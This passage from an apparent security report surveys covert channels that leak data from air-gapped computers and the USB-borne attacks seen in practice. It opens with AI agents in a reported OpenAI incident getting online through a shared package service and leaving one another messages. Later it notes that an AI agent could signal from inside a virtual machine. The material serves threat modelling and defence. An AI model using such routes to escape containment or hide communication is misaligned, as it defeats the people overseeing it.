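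Sandboxes that each have their own kernel still share a host. Vercel's microVMs and its firewall are different kinds of barrier, and AIR's certificate flaw affected only the firewall, but both run on the same host. An attacker who used PwnEscape to become root there could read other customers' microVMs and rewrite the firewall's rules. OpenAI's second set of network rules, which is outside the sandbox's own controls, should still hold if an attacker takes over one host, unless the attacker finds a password there that also works on the network equipment.

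In OpenAI's July incident, the shared part was a package service that agents could reach from inside and that had internet access. The container and the network limits were separate barriers, and the network limits held when an agent tried to connect directly, but neither stopped an agent that sent its requests through the service. OpenAI had removed the agents' shared login in early July, but they soon found another way to leave each other messages on the service.

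The odds are also for a single attempt. At one in 10,000 per attempt, an operator who runs 10,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one double failure, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Their attempts were not independent, because an exploit that works once will usually work again on the same version of the software, and the agents posted what they learned to a message board. Once one agent has found a way through and told the rest, the others' chance of getting out may be close to 100%.

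## Air-gap channels that use sound, light and heat

Disconnecting a computer from every network removes shared services like the one OpenAI's agents used to get online, but software can still use sound, light and heat as covert channels. Researchers have been building such channels for more than a decade, and most of the published demonstrations come from one university.

### The Ben-Gurion programme

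Mordechai Guri began this work in 2014 as a doctoral student at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. In 2018, he told the journalist Andy Greenberg that everyone had been talking about how to break into air-gapped computers, but nobody had been talking about how to get information out. Greenberg's WIRED profile, which Ben-Gurion University reprinted, says that Guri's team had developed a dozen channels by then. The first used radio, and the team added heat in 2015, sound in 2016 and light in 2017. Other channels from the team use magnetic fields and power lines.

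In these studies, researchers choose a part found in most computers, write software that makes it emit a signal, and try to detect the signal at increasing distances. In many of the scenarios, the attacker must infect both the isolated computer and an employee's phone to steal data.

### Loudspeakers and microphones

Before Guri started, the German researchers Hanspach and Goetz had adapted a system for underwater communication so that ordinary, unconnected business laptops could exchange data through their built-in loudspeakers and microphones. *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (Hanspach and Goetz, 2014) expands on an article they published in 2013.

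The link carried about 20 bits per second over 19.7 metres between two laptops facing each other in a corridor about 25 metres long. At that rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes about 13 seconds. The sound was near the upper limit of human hearing. Ultrasonic sound, which people can't hear, reached only 8.2 metres, partly because the laptops' audio hardware handled it less well.

Hanspach and Goetz extended the range by having laptops relay messages. They placed five around a mixed office and laboratory area, and a message took 18 seconds to pass along a chain of four. In one test, keystrokes typed on one laptop travelled through the others to a machine that emailed them out. People walking between two laptops could interrupt the link, but the software sent lost messages again until they arrived. Speech in the room had little effect.

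*SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) used a smartwatch as the receiver. A watch stays close to the computer all day and attracts little attention, but its microphone is poorer than a phone's and the wearer's arm keeps moving. Reception was best when the watch had a clear path to the computer. Guri estimates that the wearer's body could weaken the signal a thousandfold or more if it blocked that path. Typing caused little interference.

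*SmartAttack* reports a range of more than six metres and rates of up to 50 bits per second, but its results at the higher rate are erratic. With a laptop as the sender, the watch made no errors at two to four metres, got 12.5% of the bits wrong at six metres and none wrong at seven, lost the message at eight and made no errors at nine. Guri suggests that reflected sound may explain the recovery. Small samples are another likely cause. The published error rates are all multiples of one in 24, which suggests that each test sent 24 bits. If so, a single wrong bit would change the error rate by about four percentage points. The result at 5 bits per second is more convincing because the laptop test had no errors at any distance up to nine metres.

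### Computers without loudspeakers

Many secure sites ban loudspeakers, which would stop all of these channels. Guri's team responded by looking for other parts that make noise.

In *Fansmitter*, Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) varied the speed of a desktop computer's cooling fans and recorded the change in sound with a phone. They reached 15 bits per minute at one metre and 10 bits per minute at four and eight metres. A 256-bit key would take 17 minutes at the higher rate. Each published recording carried only eight bits, enough for one character, so the recordings are weak evidence of how reliably a whole key would arrive. People can also hear the fans change speed.

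The same group's *DiskFiltration* (2016) used the noise of a hard drive's moving arm to send 3 bits per second over distances of up to two metres. This channel matters less as solid-state drives, which have no moving arm, replace hard drives.

In *POWER-SUPPLaY* (2020), Guri found that an ordinary program, without administrator rights, can change the processor's workload so that components in the power supply vibrate and give off a faint sound. This source of sound is hard to remove because a computer needs its power supply. In *PIXHELL Attack* (2024), Guri made LCD screens give off a similar sound by changing what they displayed, and sent data over two metres. A later version, *PIXHELL* (2025), also cites work on graphics-card fans and CD drives.

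A ban on loudspeakers is still useful because it leaves an attacker with parts not designed to produce a clear sound. Most of these transmit data more slowly or over a shorter range than the laptop loudspeakers in the German tests.

### Lamps and screens

Light can carry data much faster. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo et al., 2023) reports that a computer's hard-drive light can send up to 4,000 bits per second to a dedicated light sensor. A phone camera can read only about 120 bits per second from the same light because the light can blink much faster than the camera records images. A one-megabyte photograph would take a little over half an hour to send to the sensor and more than 18 hours to send to the phone.

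The WIRED profile describes a drone reading a blinking light through a window, then says the method can send a megabyte in half an hour. Only a fast light sensor with a clear view of the lamp could achieve that rate. A drone with an ordinary camera would need most of a day to receive the same amount of data.

Keyboard lights are nearly as fast, at up to 3,000 bits per second per light when a light sensor receives the signal. Hard-drive lights flicker often in normal use, but keyboard lights rarely blink, so Park and colleagues consider them less covert because a user would notice.

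Guri's group also varied a screen's brightness by amounts too small for the user to see. A camera up to nine metres away could read 5 to 10 bits per second. In another study, malware on an isolated network took over the building's security cameras and signalled with their infrared lamps, whose light people can't see. Each camera could send 20 bits per second over tens of metres. This works only if the cameras are on the same network as the infected computer and somebody can place a receiver within sight of them.

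The newest demonstration, *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026), used a computer's control over its USB devices to send signals that an observer could see. On a Windows laptop, the software sent 1 bit per second by repeatedly disabling a mouse, which turned off the mouse's light. A phone plugged in to charge could receive 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second through changes in its charging state.

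The method requires administrator rights, and a mouse that keeps going dead would annoy anyone using it. It also depends heavily on the equipment. A keyboard and a wireless headset's USB adapter did not work as senders, and none of the five kinds of accessory worked on the Linux desktop. Choi and colleagues did not systematically measure the bit error rate. Their results add another part to the list of possible senders, but it is slow and conspicuous.

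### Heat

BitWhisper, which Guri's group published in 2015, used heat to send data between two computers placed side by side. One computer ran a heavy workload to raise its temperature, and the other detected the change with the temperature sensor on its motherboard. According to Park and colleagues, the two had to be within 40 centimetres of each other. The channel carried between 1 and 8 bits per hour, so a 256-bit key would take at least 32 hours and possibly more than ten days.

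Some offices have this arrangement, with an isolated computer and an internet-connected one on the same desk. Heat can travel in both directions, so an attacker can also send a short command to the isolated machine. A thermal camera can detect temperature changes from more than ten metres away, but the computer would still take just as long to warm up and cool down.

### Distance, noise and speed

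Sound and light spread out as they travel, so doubling the distance in the open cuts the power reaching the receiver to a quarter, though walls can reflect some of it back. The background noise at the receiver stays the same, so the receiver has to observe each bit for longer to tell a one from a zero. A solid wall stops most sound and light, and *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) gives this as one reason an attacker might prefer radio.

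In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data reliably:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the limit on the rate in bits per second, B is the width of the range of frequencies the channel uses, and S and N are the power of the signal and the noise. If the signal is 15 times as strong as the noise, doubling the distance lowers the limit by 44%. Once the signal is much weaker than the noise, each further doubling lowers it by nearly three-quarters. Extra noise has the same effect as a weaker signal.

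For some channels, the data rate depends less on distance than on how quickly the sender can change its signal. A fan takes seconds to change speed, so moving the receiving phone from one metre away to eight reduced the rate only from 15 to 10 bits per minute.

A channel's top speed and greatest range seldom come from the same test, because researchers put the receiver close to the computer to maximise speed and slow the transmission down to maximise range. Summaries, however, often put the two records in the same sentence. The abstract of *POWER-SUPPLaY*, for example, gives a distance of five metres and a maximum of 50 bits per second. In the paper's tables, a small desktop computer reached 50 bits per second at one metre, with 10% of the bits wrong. The longest range, six metres, came from a different computer at 5 bits per second, with 1.2% of the bits wrong. That computer does not appear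 in the paper's list of equipment.

Errors also limit how much of the received data an attacker could use. If 10% of the bits are wrong, a 256-bit key arrives with about 26 wrong bits. At that error rate, a channel that sends 50 bits per second could deliver only about 27 bits per second of usable data, even with perfect error correction.

Figures can also change as later papers repeat them. *POWER-SUPPLaY* gives the fan channel's rate as 1 bit per second, four times the rate in *Fansmitter*. Guri (2024), in *Mind The Gap*, gives the example of an attacker using ultrasonic sound to send fingerprint data to a phone several metres away in seconds. At 50 bits per second, ten seconds is enough for about 60 characters of text, so the example would need a much faster link or a very compact fingerprint record.

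The table below gives separate rates for long and short range where the tests differed. The figures for heat, the hard-drive light, security cameras and screen brightness come from the survey by Park and colleagues, not from the original experiments.

| Year | Emitting part | Receiver | Greatest distance | Bit rate | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Laptop loudspeakers | Laptop microphone | 19.7 m | About 20 per second | Corridor, laptops facing each other |
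| 2015 | Processor (heat) | Temperature sensor in another computer | 40 cm | 1–8 per hour | Computers side by side |
| 2016 | Cooling fans | Phone | 8 m | 10 per minute at 8 m; 15 per minute at 1 m | Computer laboratory with air conditioning on |
| 2016 | Hard drive (noise) | Nearby microphone | 2 m | 3 per second | Computer without loudspeakers |
| 2017 | Hard-drive light | Light sensor or phone camera | Within sight | Up to 4,000 per second with a sensor; 120 with a phone | Clear view of the light |
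| 2017 | Infrared lamps on security cameras | Infrared receiver | Tens of metres | 20 per second per camera | Clear view of the cameras |
| 2019 | Screen brightness | Camera | 9 m | 5–10 per second | Clear view of the screen |
| 2020 | Power supply | Phone | 6 m | 5 per second at 6 m; 60 per second at 60 cm | Different computers for the two results |
| 2025 | Laptop loudspeakers | Smartwatch | 9 m | 5 per second at 9 m; 50 per second at 4 m | Very short messages |
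| 2026 | USB mouse | Observer or camera | Within sight | 1 per second | Isolated laboratory, Windows laptop |

### How realistic the tests were

Eran Tromer, then a research scientist at Columbia University, told WIRED that Guri's team often tested consumer hardware, which is more vulnerable than the stripped-down machines built for high-security work. *POWER-SUPPLaY* suggests that the choice of machine matters a great deal. Guri compared the signals from six computers, and an IBM server's was the weakest. He then measured error rates on three machines that had produced strong signals, but not on the server, so those rates are little help in judging the risk to servers.

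The laboratory in *Fansmitter* contained seven workstations, several network switches and a running air conditioner, and Hanspach and Goetz made no acoustic preparations, so it is less fair to say that the researchers relied on quiet rooms. However, neither test took place in a data centre, where hundreds of server fans would make a single computer much harder to hear.

Park and colleagues conclude that every known air-gap attack works only in a limited environment. They expect real transfers to be considerably slower than the published maximum speeds and to take from minutes to several days.

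Tromer nonetheless thought that the team had made "a resounding case for the negative" on whether an air gap can prevent deliberate leaks. That conclusion is reasonable, because one working channel shows that disconnecting a computer does not guarantee secrecy. But the owner of a particular machine can't learn from this how likely a leak is, or how much data could get out before somebody noticed.

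Independent evidence is strongest for loudspeakers. Besides the German experiments, *SmartAttack* cites ultrasonic links from several other groups. In 2023, Guri and a Korean team that included Choi each published a channel using the small speaker on a computer's motherboard, and the Korean one reached 20 bits per second. Outside Ben-Gurion, Joe Loughry and David Umphress proposed using keyboard lights in 2002. The figures above for fans, hard drives, power supplies, screens and heat all come from Guri's group. Measurements by a second laboratory, on the kinds of machine that secure sites use, would be more informative than showing that another component can leak data.

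## Air-gap channels that use radio, magnetic fields and power lines

Every running computer emits radio waves, because a changing current makes a wire act as a small antenna. These waves often pass through walls that stop sound and light. Intelligence agencies recovered secrets from such emissions decades before anyone wrote software to produce them on purpose.

### From eavesdropping to transmission

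A US National Security Agency (NSA) history, declassified in 2007, traces the problem to 1943, when engineers at Bell Telephone noticed that an encryption machine caused spikes on an oscilloscope in a distant part of their laboratory. They found that they could work out the original message from the spikes. The army doubted that this mattered in practice, so the engineers set up in a building across the street from an army code room, about 25 metres away, recorded the room's signals and recovered roughly three-quarters of the text. Work on finding and limiting such leaks was later code-named TEMPEST.

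The subject stayed largely secret until 1985, when the Dutch engineer Wim van Eck showed that an ordinary television set with cheap additions could reconstruct a computer screen's picture from a distance.

The leaks from the code machine and the screen were both side channels. In 1998 Markus Kuhn and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University turned the screen's leak into a covert channel, which they called Soft Tempest. They showed that a program could make a screen emit a chosen radio signal by displaying certain patterns. An eavesdropper on a side channel receives only what the machine happens to emit, but malicious software can repeat a faint signal until it gets through, and can send a stored password that never appears on the screen. A few years later the programmer Erik Thiele released a program that used a monitor to play Beethoven's "Für Elise" on a nearby AM radio.

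### Radio

Guri's group began with AirHopper (2014), which used the cable between a computer and its screen to send data to the FM radio receivers that many phones then contained. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists its range as 7 to 22 metres and its speed as 100 to 480 bits per second in a comparison of such channels. GSMem (2015) used the wiring between the processor and the memory, which every computer needs. It reached 5.5 metres and, at best, 1,000 bits per second. It also sent data to a phone, but the attacker first had to alter the built-in software that controls the phone's radio. AIR-FI sent data from the memory to Wi-Fi equipment at 1 to 16 bits per second, and its receiver also needed altered software.

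In *Mind The Gap*, Guri lists further transmitters, including network cables and a computer's internal drive cables. *COVID-bit* (2022) recommends in its title staying at least two metres from an air-gapped computer, and in one of its scenarios an insider receives the signal. The USB channel that Choi and colleagues demonstrated in 2026 can also produce a radio signal, but they tested reception only with the antenna touching the USB cable.

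The memory channel has the most careful published measurements. In *RAMBO*, Guri (2024) used a software-defined radio, a general-purpose receiver controlled by a computer, to receive signals from three desktop PCs. At 100 bits per second, none produced any errors up to seven metres away. At 1,000 bits per second, the range fell to three metres, with 2–4% of the bits wrong, and above 5,000 the error rate was mostly over 5%. Sending a long encryption key of 4,096 bits takes 41 seconds at 100 bits per second and four seconds at 1,000. All three PCs had the same processor speed and amount of memory, so their similar results are weak evidence about other machines.

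Researchers elsewhere have also built radio channels, so the evidence for radio is stronger than for fans or power-supply noise. Sun and colleagues list BitJabber, which also uses memory and carries 100,000 to 300,000 bits per second within three metres. EMLoRa, another memory channel, worked over 40 to 137 metres but carried only 1.25 to 14 bits per second, presumably slowest at the longest range.

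Sun and colleagues achieved a better combination of range and speed by making a video cable emit signals that imitate LoRa, a radio system that small sensors and meters use to send data over long distances. LoRa receivers can pick up very weak signals, and many are already in use around towns and factories. A commercial LoRa receiver at the far end of a 40-metre office picked up about 21,000 bits per second. AirHopper, which used the same kind of cable, had a maximum range of 22 metres and a top rate of 480 bits per second. A one-megabyte photograph would take a little over six minutes to send this way, compared with more than two hours at the fastest reliable rate in *RAMBO*.

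TEMPEST-LoRa reached its headline range at a different setting. Outdoors, on a playground, a commercial receiver decoded data at 87.5 metres, but the channel can carry at most 1,160 bits per second at that setting. A software-defined radio and a better antenna extended the range to between 112 and 132 metres, depending on the cable, at a nominal 180 bits per second. At that rate, the photograph would take more than 12 hours to send.

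Sun and colleagues also defined range generously, as the farthest point at which the receiver decoded any complete message correctly. Each test message held 24 bits, so a 256-bit key would need 11 messages. At half the maximum indoor range, most settings delivered at least 80% of the messages. The signal also passed through two interior concrete walls at ten metres, but it arrived only slightly stronger than the weakest signals decoded in the other tests.

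Every cable and display the researchers tried could transmit, even though the cables had metal shielding, and the screen could be dark during transmission. The researchers used their own LoRa receivers. They suggest that an attacker could instead pick up the data through a stranger's internet-connected receiver, but they did not test this. Doing so would remove the need to plant equipment nearby, which is the main practical obstacle to most air-gap channels.

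### Magnetic fields

A radio wave consists of rapidly changing electric and magnetic fields. When it meets a sheet of metal, it drives currents in the metal, and those currents produce a field that cancels most of the wave on the other side. A closed metal box, or Faraday cage, can therefore block radio almost completely. Guri wrapped a PC in copper foil and found that the foil stopped the *RAMBO* signal.

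A Faraday cage works much less well against a magnetic field that changes slowly, because the currents the field drives in the metal are too weak to cancel it. A compass works inside a Faraday cage for the same reason, since the Earth's field hardly changes. In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) calculated that a metal box with walls up to three millimetres thick would weaken the slow fields they used by at most 5 decibels, which leaves more than half the field strength. Special magnetic alloys can do better by drawing the field into themselves, but a room lined with several layers of them is expensive and weighs several tons.

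Slow magnetic fields have a compensating weakness, which is that they fade very quickly. Current flows into a component along one path and returns along another close by, and the two paths produce opposite fields. From a distance the paths look almost like one, so their fields nearly cancel. The strength B that remains falls with the cube of the distance r:

B ∝ 1/r³

Doubling the distance from the source cuts the magnetic field to an eighth of its strength, whereas the field of a radio wave in the open falls only by half. A magnetic sensor must therefore be eight times as sensitive to work from twice as far away, so greater sensitivity adds little range.

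In the *ODINI* experiments, a program varied the processor's workload, which changed the current flowing to it and so the magnetic field around the computer. A sensor one metre away received 1 bit per second, with no errors from a server, 10% of bits wrong from a desktop PC and 20% wrong from a small office computer. The maximum rate, 40 bits per second, was free of errors only within about five centimetres, and at 20 centimetres between a fifth and a third of the bits were wrong. With a PC inside a metal cage, the sensor detected a steady signal from a metre away. A steady signal is easier to detect than a stream of data, so the evidence on cages is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

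The field strengths in *ODINI* also look about a thousand times too high. The paper reports 0.58 millitesla at 20 centimetres from a PC, roughly ten times the Earth's magnetic field. In *MAGNETO*, Guri, Daidakulov and Elovici (2018) used the same method and measured a change of about 0.6 microtesla at five centimetres. *ODINI* probably gives the wrong unit. If so, its error rates at each distance would still hold, but anyone planning shielding from the published field strengths would be badly misled.

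*MAGNETO* replaced the laboratory sensor with a phone's compass sensor. The phone had to be within 12 centimetres of the computer, and the rate was between 0.2 and 5 bits per second, so a 256-bit key would take from under a minute to more than 20 minutes. The compass does not count as a communication device, so it stays on in airplane mode. The signal also entered a shielding case made to block all of a phone's wireless links. A site that lets visitors keep their phones if they switch off the radios is still exposed, but only if a phone is very close to the computer. A different group, led by Nikolay Matyunin, had earlier sent data magnetically from a laptop's hard drive to a phone, also over a few centimetres.

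### Power lines

The same changes in workload alter how much current a computer draws from the mains, and the power cable carries those changes away from the machine. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) measured them in two places with a sensor that clamps around a cable without cutting it.

On the cable that powered the computer, a desktop PC sent 1,000 bits per second without errors. A server, probably a more attractive target, sent only 100 without errors, and at 500 bits per second more than a quarter of its bits were wrong. A Raspberry Pi, a tiny low-power computer, got 4.8% of its bits wrong even at 10 bits per second. The paper also mentions a rate of 4,000 bits per second for a more elaborate version of the signal, but it gives no error rate, and its own formula gives 3,000.

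At the building's electrical panel, the PC could send only 10 bits per second with 4.2% of the bits wrong, or 3 bits per second without errors. The main cause was interference from other equipment on the same supply, including several PCs, network switches, the office lights and a television. Distance had little effect, since such a signal fades slowly along a wire. The researchers did not report a panel test with the server.

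A clamp on the computer's own cable requires access to the room, and an attacker with that access may have easier options. The panel may be in a corridor or a basement, but *BeatCoin* (2018), a paper on stealing from offline cryptocurrency wallets, notes that the attacker needs physical access to it. At 10 bits per second, a wallet's private key would take about half a minute to leak.

In 2020 Zhihui Shao, Mohammad Islam and Shaolei Ren received data from desktop computers without a clamp, by measuring the voltage at an ordinary wall socket, which could be in another room. They reached about 28 bits per second at 27 metres. Islam and Ren had previously found that when several companies in a data centre share a power supply, one can estimate when the others are using the most power, because heavy use slightly changes the voltage on the shared lines. This side channel reveals how busy the other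 companies are, but not what data they hold.

Choi and colleagues describe two earlier projects in which software on a phone sent data to a compromised charging station by varying its workload. The station read the data from the power the phone drew, at up to 10 bits per second.

### The measurements compared

The figures for AirHopper, GSMem and EMLoRa come second-hand from Sun and colleagues. Where they give a range of distances and rates, it is not clear which rate goes with which distance.

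| Channel | Emitting part | Receiver | Distance | Bits per second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirHopper | Video cable | Phone with FM radio | 7–22 m | 100–480 | Second-hand figures |
| GSMem | Memory wiring | Phone with altered software | 1–5.5 m | 100–1,000 | Second-hand figures |
| EMLoRa | Memory wiring | Software-defined radio | 40–137 m | 1.25–14 | Second-hand figures |
| RAMBO | Memory wiring | Software-defined radio | 7 m; 3 m | 100; 1,000 | Similar desktop PCs; 2–4% errors at the higher rate |
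| TEMPEST-LoRa | Video cable | Commercial LoRa receiver | 40 m; 87.5 m | About 21,000; at most 1,160 | Office; playground |
| TEMPEST-LoRa | Video cable | Software-defined radio | 112–132 m | 180 | Playground, better antenna |
| ODINI | Current to the processor | Magnetic sensor | 1 m; 5 cm | 1; 40 | Up to 20% errors at 1 m |
| MAGNETO | Current to the processor | Phone's compass sensor | Up to 12 cm | 0.2–5 | Desktop PCs |
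| PowerHammer | Power supply | Clamp on the computer's cable | At the cable | 1,000 from a PC; 100 from a server | No errors at these rates |
| PowerHammer | Power supply | Clamp at the electrical panel | Elsewhere in the building | 10 | PC only; 4.2% errors |

All the radio and magnetic channels except TEMPEST-LoRa and EMLoRa need a receiver in the same room or just outside it. Those two could in principle work from a car park. For the power-line channels, the attacker has to reach a particular wire, which may be a long way from the computer.

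Several of these channels also work from inside a virtual machine. In *RAMBO*, fewer than 1% of the bits were wrong when the program ran in a guest, and *ODINI* found no loss of signal. *PowerHammer* also worked from a guest, but with only part of the host's signal range. The guest's code runs on the physical processor and memory, so the hypervisor cannot keep that activity from giving off a signal. An AI agent would not need to escape its virtual machine to transmit, and for the magnetic and power-line channels it would not need administrator rights either. A person or device would still have to receive the signal.

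### A data centre full of accelerators

Most of these results come from tests on a few office computers, under the same kind of laboratory conditions that critics questioned in the sound and light experiments. Companies run their large AI models in halls full of servers, each typically with several GPUs or similar accelerators. Nobody appears to have published a test of any air-gap covert channel in such a hall while the hall was in operation.

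The nearest measurement is in *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026), which is mainly about the strain GPUs place on power supplies. Ji, Pan and Xu built a small testbed from three workstations with six GPUs in total. In one experiment, they varied a GPU's workload and picked up the resulting emissions with an antenna close to the equipment. The antenna received 50 test bits, or about six characters of text, without an error at 100 bits per second. This shows only that a GPU can act as a transmitter at very short range.

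GPUs also leak signals unintentionally. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports detecting emissions related to a language model's work from a consumer graphics card one metre away, through glass. It gives much stronger evidence of recovering a model's parameters in another experiment, in which a probe was held next to the chip of a small development board running a two-layer neural network. Both are side channels, so they do not give a rate for deliberate transmission, but the accidental emissions detected at one metre are a reason to expect that software could produce a stronger signal on purpose.

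High power use should help a sender. In *ODINI*, a 12-core server produced a stronger magnetic field when more of its cores were used to transmit, and the sensor could detect it from 1.5 metres, compared with one metre for the PCs. An accelerator draws several times as much power as a desktop processor, and a server may hold eight accelerators. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, notes that strong emissions from GPUs can travel several metres.

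Noise makes these signals harder to receive, and a busy data hall has a lot of it. A few office appliances produced enough noise to cut *PowerHammer*'s data rate from 1,000 bits per second at the cable to 10 at the panel. The channel's error rate also rose sharply when the sending computer was doing heavy calculation, as accelerators do much of the time. Guri warns that intense activity on the host or in another guest could interrupt the *RAMBO* signal. Horvath and colleagues describe how the many operations a GPU performs at once obscure one another, and *Exploiting HDMI and USB Ports for GPU Side-Channel Insights* (2024) found that eavesdropping on a GPU's power use may become impossible when the computer runs several programs. No one has published figures for any of these effects in a full rack or a hall.

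The power system would also distort a signal. Ji and colleagues followed rapid changes in GPU workload from the power supply through the distribution unit to the uninterruptible power supply, the battery system that keeps servers running during a power cut. The first power supply absorbed much of the fastest variation. The battery system weakened fast changes further but strengthened some slower ones. Some variation clearly got past this equipment, but Ji and colleagues were studying disturbances and did not try to read data from it. A large data centre also has much bigger equipment than their testbed, with many more machines drawing power through each unit.

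The effect of having many identical machines is less clear. They all give off similar signals, so a compromised server's neighbours should help to mask its signal. However, an attacker could buy a machine of the same model to practise on, and software that worked on one server would probably work on the rest. Training a large model also makes thousands of accelerators start and stop work almost simultaneously, so the background noise rises and falls in large steps. Whether this would bury a covert signal or leave quiet gaps for it is an open question.

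Controlled access probably protects a data centre more than any of this. A receiver for *RAMBO* or *ODINI* would have to be within a few metres of the right server, past the guards and locked doors. TEMPEST-LoRa can reach beyond a building, but it depends on a video cable, and servers in a data centre normally run without a screen. Controlled access gives less protection in a building that several companies share, because a neighbouring customer has a legitimate reason to install equipment a few metres away. In any data centre, technicians and contractors also have legitimate reasons to install equipment that close.

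Nobody has published three measurements that an operator would need to judge the risk: how far a deliberate signal from a fully loaded accelerator server carries across a working data hall, how much of it the metal cabinets block, and whether any data can still be recovered from the power lines beyond the battery system. Governments may have made these measurements, since some set their own emission limits for sensitive equipment, but the results would probably be secret.

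## Real attacks on air-gapped networks and the defences against them

In the best-documented attacks on air-gapped networks, a USB drive carried malware onto the isolated computer. A drive could also carry the stolen data out, so the attackers had little need to transmit it using fans, screens or radio waves.

### Agent.BTZ and Stuxnet

In 2008 a worm called Agent.BTZ infected a classified US military network. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, later wrote that the infection began when someone plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency without naming it. The Russian retrospective *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (Antipov, 2026) puts the Pentagon's ordeal at 14 months. It is not publicly known whether any secrets got out.

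Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, damaged the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. The plant's control systems had no internet connection, but the malware could reach them on infected USB drives by exploiting a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. Press accounts differ on who carried it in. Stuxnet contained its own instructions for the sabotage, so it could do the damage without sending anything back. The covert channels demonstrated in laboratories are mostly ways to get data out, which a saboteur may not need to do.

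### Seventeen toolkits

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 toolkits then publicly known for attacking air-gapped networks. Its definition covered any malware that passes data covertly between an isolated machine and an attacker without a network, so a toolkit that used sound or radio would have qualified. All 17 used USB drives, and ESET found no actual or suspected use of a covert physical signal.

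Most of the toolkits first infected a computer with an internet connection, then crossed the gap when someone used the same USB drive on both sides, so the attacker could work entirely from abroad. A few involved no connected computer and apparently relied on a person at the site. All of them could carry data out, and about half could also bring in new commands.

The methods changed little in 15 years. All 17 toolkits attacked Windows, and over three-quarters used malicious shortcut files or the Windows feature that runs programs automatically from a drive. ESET attributes all of the toolkits to well-resourced, persistent groups, though experts disagree about which group was responsible for some of them, including whether the Russian-linked group Turla was behind Agent.BTZ.

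### GoldenJackal and the cases since

In October 2024 ESET described two more toolkits, both built by GoldenJackal, a little-known espionage group. The group used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and the other against a government organisation in a European Union country between May 2022 and March 2024. Building two such toolkits in five years is unusual. ESET could not tie the group to a government, although one term in the code suggests Russian-speaking developers.

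The route of the embassy attack is a sound inference, but ESET did not observe all of it. ESET found one tool that delivered programs to isolated machines on USB drives, and another, running on a connected computer, that took files from a drive and sent them to the attackers. It did not find the component that must have copied files from the isolated machine to the drive, and it does not know how the group first got in.

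In December 2025, researchers at the security company Zscaler found a campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea. Park (2026) reports in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* that the group's malware used removable drives to relay commands and stolen data between connected and isolated computers. Park names no organisation whose air gap the group crossed, so the report is stronger evidence of the malware's capabilities than of actual thefts.

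A Japanese case is better documented but may not have been an attack. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) summarises a report by the newspaper Nikkei, based on internal army documents. Counterfeit USB drives reached the army during earthquake relief in March 2024. Six of eight drives carried malware, which nobody noticed until a soldier complained of a slow computer in February 2025. Staff had connected the drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data. Nikkei linked the malware to a Chinese hacker group.

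The army's findings, published in September 2026, are less alarming. In *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明*, 三村 (2026) reports that the defence ministry described the malware as an old-fashioned program that only copied itself and could not steal data or contact anyone. The ministry found no leak and no spread to connected systems, which is a little surprising for a self-copying program. It has not confirmed any link to China, and investigators could not find out where the drive came from. The case shows that malware can sit on isolated military systems for months, but it is weak evidence of espionage.

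Some networks that people call isolated are still connected to other systems. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) describes intruders who reached a network segment with no direct internet access by moving through the organisation's other systems one after another, a route that a real air gap would have blocked.

People with legitimate access have probably taken more from isolated networks than any known malware. Guri lists Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of American military and diplomatic documents, and Edward Snowden, who reportedly copied NSA files to portable storage. *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) raised the same concern about India's isolated defence networks after a warning from the head of the air force.

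### Sound and radio outside the laboratory

No publicly confirmed attack has used software on an unmodified computer to send data across an air gap by sound, light, heat, radio or power line. Laboratory demonstrations of such channels still make news. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) covered the USB channel in October.

The best-known claim is badBIOS, malware that the security researcher Dragos Ruiu described in 2013. He said it had plagued his laboratory for three years and let infected laptops communicate by ultrasound. Malwarebytes' *badBIOS* (2013) pointed out that nobody had reviewed Ruiu's analysis and that the story was neither proven nor disproven. Nobody has publicly confirmed it since. Hanspach and Goetz's first laptop experiments, published within weeks of the story, made the ultrasound part more believable but did not show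 that the malware existed.

Spies have used radio to get data out of offline computers, but with planted hardware. Documents that Snowden leaked describe Cottonmouth, an NSA device that hid a small radio inside an ordinary-looking USB plug. It could send stolen data to a relay station up to eight miles away, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show*. PBS reported that the agency had used secret technology to reach offline computers since at least 2008. The often-quoted figure of 100,000 computers counts all the machines on which the United States had put spy software, and does not show how many had a hidden radio.

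Cottonmouth has a radio built to communicate, so it is not a covert channel in the sense used for fans and memory chips. An agency that can get such a transmitter into the room has little reason to rely on a weak signal from a video cable.

### Impractical or unnoticed

The simplest explanation for the missing attacks is that a USB drive works better. It carries gigabytes in both directions and needs no receiver. At the 100 bits per second that *RAMBO* achieved without errors, one gigabyte would take about two and a half years. The malware also usually arrives on a drive, so the attacker often already has a way to get data out. A physical channel is most attractive where drives go in but never come out, and where the secret is as small as a password or key.

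The other explanation is that such attacks happen undetected. Antivirus companies learn about new malware from reports their products send back, and ESET acknowledges that isolated computers send none. Several of the 17 toolkits ESET studied ran for years before anyone exposed them. USB attacks tend to leave traces on a connected computer, which is where ESET found some of GoldenJackal's tools. A signal sent to a hidden radio would leave no traces there, so the public record is probably biased towards USB attacks.

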